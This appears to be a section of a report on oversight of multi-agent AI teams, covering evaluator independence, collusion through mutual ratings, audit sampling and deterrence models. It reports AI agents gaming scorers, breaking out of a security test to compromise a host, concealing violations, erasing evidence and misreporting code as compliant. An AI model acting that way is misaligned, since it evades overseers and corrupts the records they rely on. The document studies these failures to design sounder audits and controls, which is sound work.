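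The team therefore needs some way to overturn a rejection, such as the arbiter in the invoice team. If an urgent fix can't wait for an arbiter, a person could release the code at once, with their name and reason in the log, and the evaluator's rejection would stay on record. This only helps if emergencies are rare, because an evaluator whose rejections are overridden half the time is only giving advice.

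### Trading approvals

Two agents can both follow the rule on every task and still depend on each other. Suppose the harness has B evaluate A's server code on Monday and A evaluate B's web page on Tuesday. Neither judges its own work or work it assigned, but if A's verdict on Tuesday depends on B's verdict on Monday, both have a reason to be lenient.

People who collude need something to trade, and agents that start each task with a fresh context have no memory of past favours. In some systems, reputation takes the place of that memory. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate one another's solutions. Ratings from agents with a better reputation carry more weight, and reputation helps determine who gets the next task.

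In an invented example of mutual approval in such a system, five agents all produce work that deserves 6 out of 10. A and B give each other 10, and every other rating is honest. Each agent's score is the average of the four ratings it receives, so A and B score (10 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 7, while the others score 6. As A and B's reputations rise, their ratings count for more, but this only raises their scores to about 7.1. If the scheduler always picks the agents with the best reputation, the initial one-point lead is enough to give A and B all the work.

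Agents may also become lenient without any exchange. Reid and colleagues warn that models trained to be agreeable with users tend to defer to the apparent consensus of other agents.

The harness could also forbid A from judging B soon after B has judged A. This prevents direct exchanges but still allows a circle in which A judges B, B judges C and C judges A. In a team with only two coding agents, the rule may leave no one to judge B. Keeping coding agents out of the evaluator pool altogether, as static separation requires, is simpler and removes the problem, but it means paying for evaluators that do nothing else.

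Where agents must rate one another, the verdict depends partly on how the ratings are weighted. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own record of how others have performed and adds other agents' reports to it with less weight, so false praise can shift the record but not dominate it. An agent has no such record of an agent it has never worked with, so it must rely on what others report.

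### When the worker reaches the evaluator

Parties other than the assigner can also influence the evaluator, as the "echo" verdicts in TeamBench showed. Better workers may also produce mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on a standard set of coding problems, using a larger set of tests to find faulty programs that had passed the original ones. Of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak model, 1.5% had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A test suite may therefore become too lenient as coding agents improve.

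Some agents go further and investigate the evaluator. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that had broken out of a security test appeared to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Agent A needs to know the acceptance criteria, but not which customers or payments the evaluator will use in its tests. Reid and colleagues also advise developers to keep scores from safety monitors out of any reward used in training, because agents may otherwise learn to evade the monitor. Similarly, if agent A is rewarded in training for every accepted task, it may learn to do whatever satisfies the evaluator, including hiding faults. Developers could avoid this by removing acceptance from the reward, but they would then need another measure of good work.

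### When scores decide who gets the next task

The evaluator can also influence assignment. If the harness automatically gives the next task to the agent with the best record, the evaluator's verdicts determine who gets it, which makes the evaluator an assigner too. When agent A gets a task this way, the evaluator's verdict on A's work is partly a verdict on its own earlier judgments of A.

Several systems use performance scores to guide later task assignment. *DART* (2026), for instance, uses each score to update the agent's reputation, which affects later rounds of allocation. Research on online piecework shows good reasons to do this. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds of reputation-based allocation. The match between agents' skills and their tasks steadily improved. A few agents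 dominated at first, but the work later became more evenly spread.

An early scoring error can still permanently exclude an agent that does sound work. Suppose agents A and B both do sound work on their first task, but the evaluator accepts A's and wrongly rejects B's. A's pass rate is now 100% and B's is 0%. If the harness always picks the agent with the higher rate, B never gets another task, because A already has one acceptance and its rate can never fall to zero. If verdicts are independent and wrong rejections occur at TeamBench's rate of 6.6%, exactly one of two sound workers would be shut out about 12% of the time.

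A wrong acceptance is much easier to correct. If the evaluator accepts faulty work from A, the harness gives A more tasks, and the results show how good A is.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the same asymmetry appears under less extreme rules. In Denrell's example, a learner twice tries something whose true average result is zero. If the average of those two results is above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more.

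- After a lucky start with an average of +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17.
- After an unlucky start with an average of −1, it is −2/3, or about −0.67.

Ten further results dilute the lucky start, while a single further result barely changes the unlucky start. If results have a standard deviation of 1, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero, even though they calculated it correctly from the results they saw. The bias disappears as results accumulate, but an agent with a poor early score gets new results slowly.

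The kind of outcome the record tracks also affects who gets work. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models employers who start with a slight preference between workers of similar ability. The other worker's disadvantage grows into a large gap in lifetime earnings if employers mainly learn from failures, but it can correct itself if they mainly learn from successes. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains why. The preferred worker gets the job first. If the employer learns only from failures, a good worker keeps the job indefinitely and the employer never learns about the other one. If the employer learns from successes, a preferred worker who doesn't produce one eventually loses the job, and the other gets a turn. By analogy, a harness that records only rejections would be more likely to leave agent B idle than one that also records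 especially good work.

Research on model routers gives some indirect evidence about AI systems. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that routers picked the model with the best overall ranking far more often than its share of correct answers justified. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a similar "routing collapse", in which routers with larger budgets increasingly choose the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would do. Routers predict a score for each model and pick the highest, so when several models are nearly tied, a tiny prediction error changes the choice.

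These findings show that small errors can concentrate work on one model, but not that the errors sustain themselves. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that they could if developers retrain a router on the results of its own choices, because the training data would then include few examples of other models succeeding. None of the systems it reviews guards against this, but all of them learned from a fixed set of past data, so their errors could not yet have fed back into training.

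The invoice team could break the loop by assigning some tasks at random and calculating scores only from those, so that an agent's record would not affect how often the harness tests it. The team should also choose the evaluator from agents that gave none of the earlier scores used to select the worker, though a small pool may soon run out of such agents.

Random assignment works slowly when it covers only a small share of tasks. If the harness assigns 10% of tasks at random between two agents, B gets about five of every hundred tasks. After its one wrong rejection, B would need nine acceptances in a row to reach a pass rate of 90%, which would take about 180 tasks in total. A team with only a few dozen tasks a month might do better to give both agents the same set of trial tasks before letting scores affect who gets work.

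## Who checks the evaluator, and when is the separation worth its cost?

Even if the invoice team's harness draws the evaluator at random, locks the criteria and hides the worker's name, the evaluator may still accept half of the faulty code it sees. To find out, the company has to check some of the verdicts against whether the code is actually faulty.

### Testing the evaluator

The simplest way to test an evaluator is to plant faults. A developer breaks working code in a known way, such as by linking the download button to another customer's invoice, and checks whether the evaluator accepts it. The planted code needs ordinary file names and an ordinary history, because an evaluator that can recognise a test may judge it more carefully than real work. The harness also has to discard the code after the test, whatever the verdict. The main weakness is that developers plant only the faults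 they think of, so a company that forgot about customers who pay in euros won't plant a currency error.

Planted faults can't show how often the evaluator rejects good work. To measure that, the company needs a test set with known answers that includes both sound and faulty work. It could build one from old tasks, using faults that customers have since reported. But answer keys can be wrong, as the doubtful test scripts in TeamBench showed, and some fields have few clear answers. In law, for example, Reid and colleagues point out that a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

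Fixed-code tests cost almost nothing to run, so they can check every real task. If the evaluator accepts an invoice whose total differs from the payment record, a script can catch the false acceptance without relying on anyone's judgement.

Random re-examination is slower, but it can reveal faults that nobody foresaw. The harness picks some finished tasks at random and sends each to a second reviewer, who gets the request, the criteria and the code but not the first verdict. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026), a mathematical model of reviewers who act one after another, shows why the first verdict has to stay hidden. Later reviewers who copy the first will always agree with it, so their agreement reveals nothing about how carefully the first one worked. Agreement is informative when they look for themselves, because correct reports then tend to survive and mistaken ones tend to be reversed.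 The program chairs in RI-Bench saw the earlier recommendation and nearly always matched it, so their agreement provided little information about how carefully it was made.

The second reviewer should also record a verdict before hearing from the agent under review. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an experiment on the blog Strange Loop Canon, an AI auditor changed its verdict to "compliant" in one in eight cases after the audited agent replied. The cases were borderline, so some of those replies may have been right, but a company that keeps only the final verdict can't check.

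Second reviewers also make mistakes. One that wrongly flags 5% of sound work will report about three faults in every 60 faultless pieces. A person can settle the cases where the two reviewers disagree, which is much less work than reviewing everything, but this won't catch faults that both reviewers missed.

### From a sample to an error rate

In a hypothetical month, the team's evaluator gives 400 verdicts. The company re-examines 60 randomly chosen acceptances and 40 randomly chosen rejections, then scales the results up to all 400.

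| Verdict | Total in the month | Re-examined | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Rejected | 100 | 40 | 32 | 80 |

About 110 pieces of work were faulty, and the evaluator accepted 30 of them, so the false-acceptance rate is 30/110, or 27%. About 290 were sound, and it rejected 20 of those, so the false-rejection rate is 20/290, or 7%. The raw sample would give a false-acceptance rate of 6/38, or 16%, which is too low because the company re-examined a larger share of the rejections than of the acceptances.

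An evaluator also can't be judged only by the share of accepted work that is faulty. That share is useful to anyone who relies on the work, but it depends on how much faulty work came in as well as on the evaluator. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that the verification firm Refine drew 100 papers at random from those that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Refine reviewed them with several AI models, and a person then looked over the serious errors. One paper in ten had at least one grave error. We can't tell from this how good the journals' referees are, because nobody checked how many flawed papers they had turned away.

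Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. For planted faults, let *n* be the number planted and *p* the share that the evaluator accepted. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, runs between

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Faults planted | Accepted | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
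| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 500 | 75 | 15% | 12% to 18% |

An evaluator that catches all 20 planted faults could therefore still miss about one fault in seven. The formula also assumes that each fault is a separate test, but twenty versions of the same currency error are closer to one test than to twenty.

Re-examination is less precise than its sample size suggests, because most accepted work is sound. Finding 6 faulty pieces in a sample of 60 gives an interval of about 5% to 20%, or 14 to 60 faulty acceptances in the month. Even if we treat the figure for rejected work as exact, the false-acceptance rate could be from 15% to 43%. The company can narrow this range by pooling samples from several months, provided it hasn't changed the model or the prompt in between.

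### Can audits deter as well as measure?

Everything so far would work on an evaluator that is indifferent to being checked. Audits of people also have a second effect, which is to make them more careful. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models this with an auditor who loses *L* if someone checks the audit and finds a missed problem. Effort β, which is also the chance of catching a problem, costs the auditor ½*k*β². If a share *b* of the work is bad and the client verifies a share *a* of audits, the auditor does best with

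β = *baL* / *k*

With *b* = 0.2 and *L*/*k* = 10, the auditor's effort is 0.2 if the client verifies 10% of audits and 0.6 if it verifies 30%. The client does better by committing to a verification rate in advance, because the auditor then responds to that rate. A client who decides after the audit has less reason to verify, since the auditor's effort can no longer change.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, drop that model's assumption that the audit finds what happened. In their model, a provider writes an AI agent's training objective and audits it at random. The agent understands the scoring rules, chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and can spend effort hiding a violation or altering the records. Agents differ in type, so an audit policy that deters one may not deter another.

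Since Gary Becker in 1968, economists have usually argued that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected sanction. Making the sanction ten times larger can therefore replace nine out of ten audits. Sanctions on people soon reach a limit, because nobody can pay more than they own and few would take a job on such terms. Gans and Holden point out that a provider can write whatever sanction it likes into an AI agent's objective.

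Agents can also hide violations, which complicates the analysis. In a simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, an agent loses 100 points if an audit detects a violation. If the agent hides the violation, it loses 3 points but halves the chance that an audit will find it.

| Agent's gain from a violation | Provider audits 5% of tasks | Provider audits 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
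| 8 | Violates openly, netting 3 | Complies |
| 30 | Violates openly, netting 25 | Violates and hides it, netting 17 |

Raising the audit rate deters the first agent but leads the second to start hiding its violations, so audits go from finding every violation they examine to finding only half. One of Gans and Holden's main results is that stronger auditing causes the violations it doesn't deter to be better hidden. A provider that saw fewer faults per audit might wrongly conclude that its agents had improved.

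A larger sanction solves the problem as long as hiding leaves some evidence. Even if the provider audits only 1% of tasks, a sanction above 5,400 points deters the second agent, because at 5,400 the expected loss from a hidden violation (1% × ½ × 5,400 = 27) equals the agent's gain minus the points it spends on hiding. But if the agent can erase all the evidence for 3 points, it nets 27 points whatever the audit rate or sanction.

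Gans and Holden therefore find that rare audits deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which tasks the provider will audit. Where an agent can erase the evidence, the provider has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. The invoice team's evidence survives because no agent can alter the log. To keep agents from learning which tasks will be audited, the harness should choose them only after the verdicts are in. It is also easy to compare the evaluator's claims with the log. If the evaluator says it tested ten invoices but the harness logged no commands, it has left a false record.

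The provider can also reduce the gain from a violation by giving credit for stopping. Market Business News describes a case from the paper in which the task is unsolvable and the agent gets credit only for completing it. If the only penalty for cheating is losing that credit, the agent does no worse by cheating than by stopping. If completion earns 10 points, and the provider audits 20% of tasks and catches all cheating in them, cheating earns 8 points on average. The agent then stops only if an honest report of failure earns more than 8. Credit that high could lead agents to give up on difficult tasks they could have finished.

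Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they had got those answers, so they continued and looked for ways to defeat the check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Expecting an audit changed the agents' behaviour largely by making them try to conceal what they had done.

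*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident with different mathematics, also singles out access to the records. In that model, agents attack when they expect an audit, can reach the record and doubt that anyone will catch them tampering. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the attack, but putting the record out of reach works whatever the agents believe. According to the paper, deterrence fades if agents see others break the rules for days without consequence, so some detections have to be real and visible.

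Both papers are theoretical and fit their models to an incident that had already happened. The closest experiment is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which gave coding agents chances to cheat on tests. In the registered part of the study, a warning that someone would review the work deterred one of the models, while an explicit rule against cheating deterred all of them. The agents couldn't access the log of their actions, but they could still mislead in what they wrote. They described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22% of reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of solutions. A log that agents can't access makes misleading reports detectable, but someone still has to compare the two.

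The mixed result for warnings is a reason to be cautious about deterrence in AI agents generally. A sanction in a training objective affects an agent only through training, and the agent may learn slowly from a very large but very rare penalty because most violations go unpunished. Mistaken audits also penalise honest agents. With a 1% audit rate, a 1% error rate and a penalty of 5,400 points, an honest agent loses 0.54 points per task on average, which could make it reluctant to attempt anything doubtful. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits, not rare ones, curb rent-seeking (roughly, earning reward without doing more useful work), though it used small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

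*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a scheduler that tries to choose the combination of checks most likely to catch a fault within a fixed budget. It randomises which claims get checked, since an agent that games the system can ignore audits it can predict. The scheduler ranks checks by strength per unit of cost and buys from the top, which can miss the best combination. With a budget of 5, it would choose a script that catches 30% of faults at a cost of 1 and a second model that catches 40% at a cost of 2, for a combined 58%, even though a person could catch 70% at a cost of 5. The 58% also assumes that the script and the model miss faults independently of each other.

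### When a separate evaluator pays for itself

With these error rates, a company can work out whether to take the verdict away from the assigner. For each task, let

- *f* be the chance that the work is faulty,
- *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> the false-acceptance rates without and with a separate evaluator,
- *L* the loss from accepting a faulty piece of work,
- *e* the cost of the separate evaluator,
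- *r* the added rate at which sound work gets rejected, and
- *C* the cost of redoing rejected work.

Separation prevents a loss of *L* in a share *f*(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>) of tasks. It costs *e* every time, plus *C* whenever the new evaluator rejects sound work that the assigner would have accepted. It is therefore worth having when

*f*(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>)*L* > *e* + (1 − *f*)*rC*

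With *a*<sub>0</sub> = 0.7, *a*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4, *L* = 100, *e* = 2, *r* = 0.1 and *C* = 20, separation saves 6 per task and costs 3.6 if 20% of the work is faulty. If 10% is faulty, it saves 3 and costs 3.8. The savings equal the costs at *f* = 12.5%, but this threshold changes considerably with the other values.

| Change from the example | Separation pays when the fault rate exceeds |
|---|---|
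| None | 12.5% |
| An accepted fault costs 1,000 | 1.3% |
| The separate evaluator still accepts 60% of faulty work | 33% |
| It rejects an extra 30% of sound work | 22% |
| It costs 10 per task | 37.5% |

A payment system can justify a separate evaluator even if its agents rarely make mistakes, while a draft of an internal memo probably can't. *L* should include only the loss beyond what it would have cost to repair the fault straight away, since a rejected fault also needs repair, but it should count the cost of searching for similar faults later. An extreme example is OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity, which it began after discovering several unauthorised intrusions and which reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day (*The Indian Express*, *When AI agents slip the leash*).

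The fault rate and the gain from separation are probably related. Difficult tasks have more faults, which favours separation, and TeamBench's teams helped most where a single agent did worst. But an evaluator may understand difficult work less well, so *a*<sub>1</sub> could rise with *f*. A company should estimate the numbers separately for each kind of task.

It also needs enough data to estimate *a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>. If the orchestrator accepts 14 of 20 planted faults and a separate evaluator accepts 8 of another 20, the difference is 0.3, but its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.54. With 100 faults each and the same acceptance rates, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.42. At a fault rate of 20%, a difference of 0.16 would save 3.3 per task, slightly less than the cost of 3.6. Giving the orchestrator and the evaluator the same faults would usually narrow the interval, because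 differences in difficulty would then cancel out.

If people have to review every rejection, *C* rises as the queue grows. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator whose AI flags violations for human reviewers. When the reviewers are already at capacity, the AI's false-alarm rate matters as much as its ability to detect violations, and partial investment in AI can congest the review queue instead of deterring violations. The same could happen to the invoice team. Out of 1,000 tasks with a fault rate of 10%, the separate evaluator would correctly reject 60 and wrongly reject at least 90, so most of the tasks sent to reviewers would be sound.

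### What small organisations do instead

A shop with one bookkeeper can't divide authorisation, custody and recording among three people, and auditors don't usually expect it to. They look instead for compensating controls, which are other checks that reduce the same risk.

The most common control is review by the owner, who opens the bank statement before the bookkeeper sees it and compares a few payments with the invoices. Some businesses require a second signature on payments above a fixed sum. Others make the bookkeeper take two weeks' holiday while somebody else does the job, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to be discovered when the person committing it is away. Surprise cash counts and a monthly reconciliation by an outside accountant serve a similar purpose. Most of these controls find a problem after it has happened, so they suit losses that the business can recover.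 They also need a reviewer who understands the records and leaves some evidence of the review.

A company with a single orchestrator that assigns and judges work can copy most of these checks. A person can read a few randomly chosen accepted tasks each week and approve anything that moves money. A model from another supplier can re-examine a sample, as the outside accountant does. In place of the bookkeeper's holiday, the company can hand the open tasks to a new orchestrator that hasn't read the old one's messages, although a copy of the same model may repeat the old one's mistakes.

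Sampling is also useful when, under the cost rule, separation costs slightly more than it saves. In the example with a fault rate of 10%, sending one task in twenty to a separate evaluator costs 0.19 per task and saves 0.15. For the net cost of 0.04 per task, the company gets a running estimate of the fault rate and can have the evaluator check every task if the rate rises above 12.5%.

### The laboratory that rates its own agents

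A company that buys a team of agents can ask someone else to test it, but the laboratories that build the models also deploy them, use them for research and publish assessments of how they perform.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models as raters, so the raters belong to the same family as the model being rated. The company also chose the work and the scale.

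It isn't obvious which way this would bias the result. Judges tend to be generous to models that resemble them, which could inflate Claude's share, and a rater might also miss places where a human researcher had quietly rescued a project. Outsiders could check the ratings by rating 100 randomly chosen pieces of the work without seeing the original scores. A result of 26% would then have an interval from about 18% to 35%, which is wide but narrow enough to reveal a large error.

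External reviewers have found gaps in a laboratory's assessment of its own model. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) claiming that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists the reviewers' objections. One is that the case assumed, without giving evidence, that the laboratory's human oversight would work. Another is that a model with little awareness of its situation could still do harm if it came across leaked credentials or had overly broad access to tools. The laboratory had identified some of the other weaknesses itself, for example that an agent may act too fast for people to oversee it, so self-assessment can still be informative.

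Outside testing of this kind is not yet common. The MIT AI Agent Index found that 23 of 30 leading agents had no third-party testing and 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, which covers consumer agents, adds that developers and deployers have no required or standard way to disclose conflicts of interest.

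Two developments could change this. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028.

How much either achieves will depend on who appoints the auditors, who pays them and who can dismiss them. A laboratory that holds all three powers can shop around for a lenient evaluator, as the plants in Gujarat could. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a committee of the company's board makes these decisions. But a laboratory's directors still have an interest in a favourable report if it affects the company's value, so a regulator or a common fund would be a more impartial choice. Outside appointment is also difficult, because few people understand these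 systems well and many of them have worked for the laboratories.

The auditors will also need evidence that neither the laboratory nor its agents can alter. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to require independent review and access to the records of any incident. Access doesn't help much if an agent has already edited those records. It would be safer to send the evaluators a copy of each log entry as the system writes it, because they could then detect later changes to the laboratory's version by comparing it with their own.
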